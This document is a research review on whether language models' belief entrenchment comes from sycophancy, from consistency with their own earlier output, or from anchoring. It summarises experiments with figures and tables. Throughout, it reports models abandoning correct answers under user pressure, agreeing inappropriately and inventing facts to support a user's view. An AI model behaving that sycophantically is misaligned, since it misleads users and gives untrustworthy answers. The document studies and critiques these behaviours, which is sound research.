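Developers train language models on human approval as well as on reasoning, and this could make a model sycophantic and its reasoning one-sided. A sycophantic model tends to shift its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want, whereas a model with confirmation bias favors its own belief. When the user and the model lean the same way, both faults lead to the same one-sided text. When they disagree, a sycophantic model gives up its belief instead of keeping it as an entrenched model would.

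Agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist.

### How training on approval can produce it

In the usual method, people choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the preference model will reward agreement and the assistant will learn to agree.

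Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants for sycophancy, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the researchers replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To test whether human approval was responsible for sycophancy, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than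 about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers.

The preference model for Claude 2 rated a sycophantic answer above a plain correction of the user's mistake 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 drafts and the correction came without any explanation. When the truthful answer explained why the user was wrong, it usually received the higher rating, although the sycophantic answer was still rated higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this stage began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributes too.

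Newer evidence suggests that the effect of human approval depends on who gives it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. They argue that the preference for agreeable answers is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their Chatbot Arena breakdown is less reassuring, because the difference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to the invalid moral claims.

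Training can amplify a preference for agreement, though the best direct test found only a small effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with an AI judge that rewarded either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models rewarded for the opposites. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%, so most of the sycophancy in this model came from something other than rewarding these values.

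### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy remains common, but its rate varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions written to provoke it and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user who supposedly asked the question raised the rate by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

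Models that reason before answering can also be sycophantic. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models questions about images and kept the questions each model answered correctly. A user then proposed a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or in a second message after the model had answered. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

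| Model | Same message | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

In the second setting, the model could see its own correct answer and the reasoning behind it. Grok gave in much less often there, but Claude gave in more often.

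### From a user's opinion to apparent entrenchment

Sycophancy could explain belief entrenchment through the following argument:

1. The prompt reveals which way the user leans.
2. The model infers that the user wants agreement.
3. The model's reasoning gathers support for the user's view.
4. An observer who compares the model's earlier and later beliefs sees them move further in the direction they already leaned.

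The prompt often does not reveal the user's opinion. The forecasting questions that He and colleagues used, for example, are about whether an event will happen and do not include what the user expects. Yet most of the forecasting setups with chains of thought had significantly positive Martingale Scores. Sycophancy could explain these scores only if the model guessed what the user hoped for without any information about the user. It is a more plausible explanation on r/ChangeMyView, where the posters do hold opinions and the scores were higher. But these posters want counterarguments, so a sycophantic model might disagree with them.

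Some evidence suggests that models adapt to what they know about a user. In the experiments with profiles, the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement, while somebody else's changed little. Other results fit less well with the idea that models respond to how much the user wants agreement. Islam and colleagues found that simply asserting the wrong answer in the same message as the question worked 58% of the time, while expressing strong conviction about it worked only 24% of the time, even though a user with strong convictions presumably wants agreement more. Models may treat a bare assertion as information and a declaration of confidence as opinion. Or the wrong answer may influence the model just by being in the context, which would be closer to anchoring.

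Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning gathers support for the user's view. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggested wrong answers to six older models and compared their direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought. The suggestion came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often each model switched to the suggested answer on questions it answered correctly without a suggestion.

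| Model | User's suggestion: direct → with reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If reasoning mainly served to justify the user's view, sycophancy should have risen. All six models were more sycophantic on questions of opinion, which are closer to r/ChangeMyView, but reasoning usually reduced it there too.

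Some chains of thought did argue for the user's answer, using invented facts, faulty calculations or a one-sided set of reasons. In three open models, Feng and colleagues also measured how much the model internally favored its own answer over the suggested one at ten points along the chain. This preference changed as the model reasoned, so the suggestion had not settled the outcome at the start.

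When the reasoning turns sycophantic, the final answer seems to depend on it. Islam and colleagues restored the reasoning each model had written before the user objected, then let the model answer again. On MathVision, a set of math problems with figures, this corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers. However, a correct solution in the context would help almost any model, so the result doesn't show how the faulty reasoning arose.

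### When agreement would look like entrenchment

Even a thoroughly sycophantic model has a positive Martingale Score only under certain conditions. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. As it reasons, each belief moves a tenth of the way toward the user's view, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| User's view | 0.6 becomes | 0.4 becomes | Martingale Score |
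|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the side the model leans toward | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Always on the other side | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.6 |
| "Yes" on half of each group | 0.59 on average | 0.41 on average | −0.1 |
| Always "yes" | 0.64 | 0.46 | −0.1 |

Only the first row looks like entrenchment. That pattern could occur if the model leaned toward the user's view as soon as it read the prompt, before anyone measured its prior, and then leaned further as it reasoned.

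But r/ChangeMyView may be closer to the last row. If each question asks whether the poster's statement is right, the user's view is always "yes". A sycophantic model would then raise all its beliefs, and raise the low ones more because they have more room to rise. That predicts a negative score, but the scores with chains of thought were all positive. Sycophancy could still produce a positive slope if the model supported only users whose views it already found plausible, but then much of the slope would come from the model's own prior.

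In sycophancy experiments, the user usually proposes an answer that the model doesn't hold. The main finding is that models abandon their own answers, which is the opposite of becoming entrenched in their own beliefs. A model can have both faults, but a high rate of giving in to users is not evidence that it also becomes entrenched when it reasons without user input.

### The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew

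In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that became notorious for sycophancy, and soon withdrew it. He et al. ran some tests on it before the withdrawal. The table compares its Martingale Scores with those of the version available on 7 May, all measured with chains of thought.

| Questions and system prompt | Withdrawn version | 7 May version |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView, no system prompt | 0.070 | 0.067 |
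| r/ChangeMyView, told to defend its belief | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| Forecasting, no system prompt | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Forecasting, told to defend its belief | 0.080 | 0.090 |

If sycophancy were the main cause of the scores on r/ChangeMyView, the withdrawn version should have scored much higher there. With no system prompt, the difference was only 0.003, and with the instruction to defend its belief, the withdrawn version scored slightly lower.

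This is weak evidence, because the testing was limited and the two versions received different prompt designs. The withdrawn version may also have been unusually sycophantic in personal conversations without being any more sycophantic toward a Reddit post. A better comparison would run both versions on identical questions, with and without a statement of the user's opinion.

### Beliefs that change in conversation and while reading

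Models can also change their beliefs a great deal over a long session. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between the same two opposing statements before and after giving them something to discuss or read. GPT-5 shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Grok 4 shifted in 27.2% after reading political texts.

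These percentages count changed answers, so they don't measure how far a belief moved. A model whose belief goes from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as changed, while one whose belief goes from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19. GPT-5 changed its answer more than twice as often as Claude, but its average movement was about one and a half times as large. Some changes may also be random, since a model evenly split between two answers will often give a different one when asked again.

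GPT-5's discussion partner was another language model that held the opposing view and whose instructions allowed it to argue persuasively. Giving in to such a partner resembles sycophancy, but it may also be a reasonable response to new arguments. In a version where only the partner tried to persuade, GPT-5 changed its answer most often when the partner relied on facts and research (72.7% of cases). It changed its answer in 60.8% of cases when the partner appealed to values. To tell deference from persuasion, an experimenter could have the partner repeat its opinion for ten rounds without giving reasons.

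Sycophancy is a poor explanation for the reading result because no user expressed an opinion or challenged the model's answer. The prompt contained a text of up to 80,000 words and asked the model to summarise the parts that captured the text's spirit. The models' beliefs generally moved toward the politics of the text, so the text, or the act of summarising it, seems to have influenced them.

Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each political question to find out which part of the text mattered. In this smaller test, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information.

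The sycophancy account could still hold if the model guesses the user's politics from their choice of book. That would explain why masking the relevant sentences made so little difference. An experimenter could test this by adding a line in which the user says they are reading the book to criticise it. A sycophantic model should then stop moving toward the book's politics, or move away from them.

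Neither result looks like entrenchment. In both, models often left the side they had started on, which an entrenched model would have defended.

### When "confirmation bias" means the user's framing

Some researchers use the term confirmation bias for a model's tendency to follow the wording of a prompt. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) describes "input confirmation bias", in which a prompt implies a preferred answer and the model reinforces it. In the paper's example, a neutral question asks what current evidence shows about the effects of small doses of the food additive MSG. A biased question asks which specific health risks scientists have proven MSG to cause, and a model may respond by listing alleged harms, even though the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe.

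They describe a model's answer as a mixture:

P(z | x) = ∫ P(z | x, θ) P(θ | x) dθ

Here x is the prompt, z is the answer, and θ is the set of hidden factors that affect the response, such as an assumption that MSG is harmful. Changing the wording of the prompt changes P(θ | x), the weight that each factor receives. The method, MoLaCE, uses pairs of prompts with opposite slants to find a direction in the model's activations. It then runs the model several times, shifting the activations along that direction by a different amount each time, and combines the results.

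This may well make answers more accurate, but although Kim and Torr cite Nickerson's definition, they address a different problem. Nickerson described a bias towards beliefs that the reasoner already holds. Kim and Torr compare answers to differently worded prompts, so they don't need to measure what the model believed beforehand.

Their definition also includes cases where the model does what the user asked. One of their biased prompts is a request for evidence supporting the view that MSG is harmful. A list of such evidence is a proper answer, and Kim and Torr acknowledge that one-sided answers are fine when the user wants only one side. The model makes a mistake if it presents the list as the overall state of the evidence or leaves a false assumption in the question uncorrected.

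The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a model gives the claim that MSG is safe a probability of 0.95, and a leading question lowers this to 0.60. This drop is confirmation bias under Kim and Torr's definition, but under Nickerson's, a model with a strong confirmation bias would have defended its existing belief and stayed near 0.95. Training a model to resist leading questions could therefore reduce confirmation bias in Kim and Torr's sense while increasing it in Nickerson's.

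## Consistency with earlier output as an explanation

Consistency pressure is the pull of a model's own earlier output on its later output. Unlike sycophancy, it doesn't require a user whose opinion the model can detect, so it could affect the answer to a forecasting question that gives no hint of what anyone hopes for. It is different from "self-consistency," a method in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

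The proposed mechanism starts with pretraining, which teaches a model to predict how a text continues. Most of that text comes from people, who seldom reverse their position partway through a piece. An essay that opens with a claim usually goes on to defend it. Writers do change their minds while drafting, but they tend to delete the version they abandoned. A model that has learned from finished texts, and can't delete its own first sentence, is likely to keep supporting what that sentence said.

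A model is often right to rely on its earlier text. When it adds a column of numbers, for example, it has to use the partial sum it wrote a line before. This reliance becomes a bias if the model treats having given an answer as further evidence for that answer.

### The hypothesis lock-in model

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath turn this idea into a formal model with three premises:

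1. The model draws a first guess h₀ from the answers that seem plausible given the question.
2. It writes each later piece of reasoning Rₜ on the basis of the question, the guess and all the reasoning so far. As the text grows, the next piece becomes more likely to support h₀, or at least no less likely.
3. The model's stated confidence rises with the share of the text that supports h₀.

After t pieces of reasoning, that share is

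C = (1/t) × Σ 1[Rᵢ supports h₀]

where the bracket counts 1 for a supporting piece and 0 for any other. Suppose the first four pieces have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of supporting the guess. The expected share rises from 0.60 after the first piece to 0.75 after the fourth, and confidence rises with it. Whether the answer is right depends only on h₀, which the model drew before it started reasoning, so accuracy doesn't change. If first guesses are right 70% of the time and reasoning raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.95, a well-calibrated model ends up overconfident by 25 percentage points.

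The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the share of supporting text grows as the chain gets longer. The paper gives two reasons for this premise: the opening words remain available to the model as it writes each new word, and training on human preferences rewards answers that sound coherent and confident. Neither reason shows that the share grows, and a longer chain also has more chances to run into a contradiction, such as a failed check.

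The studies of early commitment found that language models often change their first guess in the chains measured, and the paper acknowledges that real models can revise a guess midway, especially when they reason at length. The lock-in model could still describe what happens after the last revision, past the commitment boundary, but it doesn't explain how the language model reached the answer it has already settled on by then.

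The paper's data are limited. Hiremath and Hiremath wrote 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The correct answer is 8, but the tempting answer is 10. The researchers could score both the answer and the confidence in only 574 of the 1,368 responses. If models are more likely to give a usable number when they are confident, excluding the other responses inflates the measured overconfidence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they tested at more than one reasoning length. Its confidence column adds the reported overconfidence to the accuracy.

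| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The paper's reported calibration errors can't be right under its own definition. They were lowest with the most reasoning, which would otherwise be awkward for a theory that predicts growing overconfidence. The paper defines calibration error as the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence, which can never be smaller than the overall gap. A model that is overconfident by 24.5 points must therefore have an error of at least 0.245, but the paper reports 0.015.

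Overconfidence halved between no reasoning and the most reasoning because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3. But confidence was already above 95% without any reasoning, so it had almost no room to rise, and the experiment is weak evidence for or against lock-in.

The paper also offers repeated errors as evidence of lock-in. Asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, the model wrongly answered "yes" with full confidence, both without reasoning and after brief reasoning. But these were separate runs, and the second run's context did not include the first answer. A mistake learned in training would recur even if the model's earlier text had no influence. To show lock-in, an experimenter would have to change the first guess inside a chain and check whether the rest of the chain followed it.

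Hiremath and Hiremath propose, but have not tested, stopping the reasoning once the model's stated confidence exceeds a separate estimate of its accuracy by 0.10. The estimate could come from continuing the chain five times and counting how many continuations agree. They concede that this fails when all the samples agree on a wrong answer. Lock-in would make such agreement common, because every continuation would start from the same first guess. New chains that start from the question alone would be a better check.

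### Showing a model its own answer

The most direct evidence for consistency pressure comes from an experiment that varied whether a model could see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Most of the analysis concerns Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered without a chain of thought.

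In the first turn, the model chose an option, and the researchers measured its confidence from the token probabilities, which they had rescaled to match its accuracy of about 76% on 40,000 other questions. In the second turn, the model saw the question again and gave a final answer. Its first answer was visible or replaced by "xx". The prompt also described advice from another language model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could combine these conditions freely. They tested all 36 combinations on 2,000 questions each.

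This design would be impossible with people, who remember what they have just said. A language model's only record of its earlier answer is the text in its context, so replacing the answer with "xx" removes it completely.

Gemma changed its initial answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to view an option more favourably once they have chosen it.

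Some of that difference may come from sampling noise. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and is sampled twice will give two different answers 18% of the time without any change in belief. Showing the model its first answer lets it repeat that answer, which removes these accidental reversals. The reported averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of hidden answers when it had no advice, so the noise is not negligible.

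The change in confidence is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to draw. Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 0.21. The next table compares the model's final confidence with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give after the same advice. Positive numbers mean too much confidence in the first answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
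|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In the first row, the model received no new information and nobody expressed an opinion, so neither new evidence nor sycophancy can explain the rise in confidence. The increase is also harmful. If answers given with 0.75 confidence are right 75% of the time, raising them all to 0.96 worsens their Brier score from 0.19 to 0.23.

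This fits the definition of belief entrenchment, but the effect is much larger than any in the studies of chains of thought. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 to two claims, moving each by 0.21 towards the side it already favoured would give a Martingale Score of 0.84. He and colleagues report average one-step scores of around 0.1 or lower for chains of thought. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different models and measures, but it suggests that an ordinary paragraph of reasoning affects belief far less than a finished answer already in the text.

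The experiment measures confidence as the probability that the model's next word, after "My final answer is:", will be the letter it gave before. A model might tend to repeat its earlier answer without rating that answer as more likely to be true. The experiment establishes a strong tendency to repeat the answer, but other studies are needed to show whether the model also rates the answer more highly when asked about it directly.

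### Too much weight on disagreement

The same model overreacted when the adviser disagreed. If c is the model's confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives a confidence after disagreement of

(1 − a)c / [(1 − a)c + a(1 − c)]

If a model's confidence is 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep its answer. With hidden answers, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule. A fall of that size in this example would take confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by 1.1 times the correct amount.

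By the same formula, the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. In practice, Gemma needed far more confidence than that to resist:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is striking because the prompt explains that 50% is random chance, so the advice contained no information. Naming an option may have been enough to pull the model towards it, which would be a form of anchoring. But in that case, advice that agreed with the model's answer should also have had too much effect, and it hardly did.

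Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their models did not show confirmation bias, at least in this task, because the models gave no special weight to supporting advice. When the first answer was visible, confidence was usually above 0.9 even without the advice, which left supporting advice little room to raise it. The conclusion therefore depends on the trials where the first answer was hidden. A model can thus become more confident for no reason and still respond too strongly to evidence against its answer.

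The other models showed the same combination in different proportions.

| Model | Switched after disagreement: hidden → visible | Confidence added by seeing the answer | Response to disagreement, as a multiple of the correct update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% → 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% → 39.2% | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% → 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% → 36.2% | not available | not available |

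Seeing its earlier answer did little to stop GPT-4o from changing it when the adviser disagreed. Most of the difference between hidden and visible answers came from the condition without advice, where sampling noise matters most. In that condition, the model changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors nearly cancelled out when the model could see its answer and the adviser disagreed. Its final confidence was within 0.01 of the correct value on average, so a test that used only this condition would have missed both errors.

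The researchers also tested a small DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters. The paper lists it as "DeepSeek R1", but it is not the reasoning model of that name. They dropped it from further analysis because it could not follow the advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

### Does it matter whose answer it is?

Kumaran and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect.

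The first experiment tested whether the model copies its earlier answer regardless of the question. The researchers gave it the trivial task of choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. Still, it kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, and it might have kept more if the mistakes had been harder to see. These figures average over all kinds of advice.

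Another possible explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained the relevant facts as well as the first answer. The model still changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). According to the main text, this effect was no smaller than the original one, but according to the caption of a supplementary figure, it was significantly smaller.

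In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it couldn't. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency rather than anchoring to any earlier response.

The result is also evidence against the simplest version of the consistency explanation, in which models just continue whatever text came before. If that were true, an earlier answer should have had some effect no matter who had supposedly written it. The effect seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own, perhaps because the dialogues it was trained on contain speakers who stand by what they have said.

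However, the prompt in this experiment also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer for that reason, and it might have ignored its own answer after the same warning. A fairer test would list the other model's accuracy as 76%, the same as Gemma's.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, avoided this problem by changing only where the answer appeared. They showed a model a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer was either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU.

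All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the token probability of "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "very high". The difference varied greatly between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

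These questions are about whether the answer is correct, so a reluctance to write a different letter doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, and only one can be right, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Adding 16 points to each is incoherent because it raises the total by 0.63. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, with more confidence in the user's answer than in the model's own.

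Part of the gap could also come from unusually low confidence in the user's answer, because a user who proposes an answer and then asks whether it is correct may seem to doubt it. A third condition, with the answer attributed to a textbook or to nobody, would show whether confidence rose for the model's own answer, fell for the user's, or both.

Ownership is also not the main source of overconfidence. In a separate test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to the answer options. They found that training a pretrained model to be an assistant raised calibration error by 13 points on average, and that adding the chat format raised it by less than 3 more.

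*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) provides further evidence that the model's role matters. It found a choice-supportive bias in language-model agents that grew when the agents seemed to be in control of the choice. The bias also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and may be weaker in larger models.

When a model criticises and revises its own draft, a procedure known as self-refinement, a preference for its own answers could lead it to overrate the draft and leave mistakes in place, or to favour the revision because it wrote it. The experiments with answers in different turns make this plausible, but they measured confidence and did not ask the models to revise anything. The remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose would be easy to try here by presenting the model's draft as the user's text before asking for an assessment. However, the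 model might then overrate the draft to please the user.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's earlier output can also affect its later work when the task involves no opinion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models nearly always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

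Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each addition separately, so the drop was not just one early mistake carried forward. If the total should be 45 but the model has written 40, and the next number is 12, then 52 counts as correct.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made. Larger models were less affected by the length of the conversation but no less affected by the errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and a Qwen3 model, were nearly perfect after a correct history and got steadily worse as the share of inserted errors rose.

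Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and relate it to the snowballing of hallucinations, in which one false statement leads a model to produce others that support it. In the running-total task, however, the model becomes more likely to make mistakes in general, and its new errors don't support the old ones. They suggest that this resembles learning from examples in the prompt, since a model that sees a long series of wrong sums may continue the pattern. The experiment shows that a model's apparent past output can change what it does next, which the lock-in model requires, but it doesn't show a belief becoming more extreme.

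The effect also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter that went up by 1 at each step, and it stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The paper attributes the difference to the dictionary lookup and two-digit addition that the running total required.

### What reasoning models do with their earlier answers

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not eliminate self-conditioning, and telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

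Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the protection. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. Alternatively, the protection may come from the format, because the software removed the thinking from earlier turns and the models' new thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models without a thinking mode, which supports the second explanation.

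If reinforcement learning makes models less influenced by earlier text in general, it should also reduce entrenchment within a single chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek R1's low Martingale Scores would be one example. If it works by making models ignore earlier turns, it won't reduce entrenchment within a chain, because a model can't ignore its current chain in the same way.

Evidence from o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, is less encouraging. In the latitude task, it changed 18.1% of its answers when it could see them and 42.6% when it could not. The difference was larger than for any of the other models, but the researchers tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition and could not measure its confidence. Without that measurement, we cannot tell how much of the difference is sampling noise.

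Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right. This also holds for four newer reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B. The models rated their confidence before they knew they would have to choose whether to keep their answers. In Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which answered without reasoning, the activations just after the answer already indicated whether the model would keep it. A rise in stated confidence during reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model has found new support for its answer.

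A model that readily stands by an answer may still be able to drop it. The small model that recovered from Zhou and colleagues' planted mistake did so by returning to a solution from earlier in its chain, so it was still being consistent with earlier output. A stricter test would plant the wrong answer before the model had found the right one, so that it could recover only by contradicting everything it had written.

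## Anchoring as an explanation, and tests that separate the three

Anchoring occurs when a value already in the context pulls a later estimate toward it, regardless of who supplied the value or whether it is informative. A sycophantic model moves toward a value because the user seems to favour it, and a model under consistency pressure moves toward a value because it gave that value itself. A model that anchors would move toward the same value even if a die roll had produced it.

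In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment on people. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in a group whose wheel stopped at 65. A 55-point difference between two meaningless numbers moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of that difference.

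In another experiment from the same paper, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little, so their anchor was a partial result they had computed themselves. A language model's chain of thought contains many such partial results, which makes anchoring hard to distinguish from consistency pressure unless an experimenter changes where the value appears to come from.

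### Irrelevant numbers in language models

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the probabilities that six open models gave to candidate answers. Numerical anchors mostly shifted these probabilities in the expected direction, but the size of the shift varied a lot between models. Some of the questions and anchors were new, because a model may have memorised the famous examples. The paper also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, by averaging the effect of including that part over all combinations of the others. The part containing the anchor did not necessarily contribute more when the anchoring effect was stronger, so it remains unclear how the anchors act.

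Earlier work reviewed in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's confidence affects how much an anchor shifts its answer. Models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them. A Bayesian would also revise a weak belief more than a strong one if the anchor were informative, but an arbitrary anchor should not change a belief of any strength.

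Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning protects a model from anchors. The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and four of them reasoned before answering. Each model read five management scenarios, with and without a numerical anchor, and chose an option on a scale of 7 or 11 steps. The score for each scenario is

score = (average option with anchor − average option without) / (number of options − 1)

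with the sign set so that a positive score means movement towards the anchor. If the average choice on an 11-step scale rises from 5.0 to 6.6 after a high anchor, the score is 0.16. The actual average was 0.163, and all seven models had positive averages, from 0.11 to 0.20.

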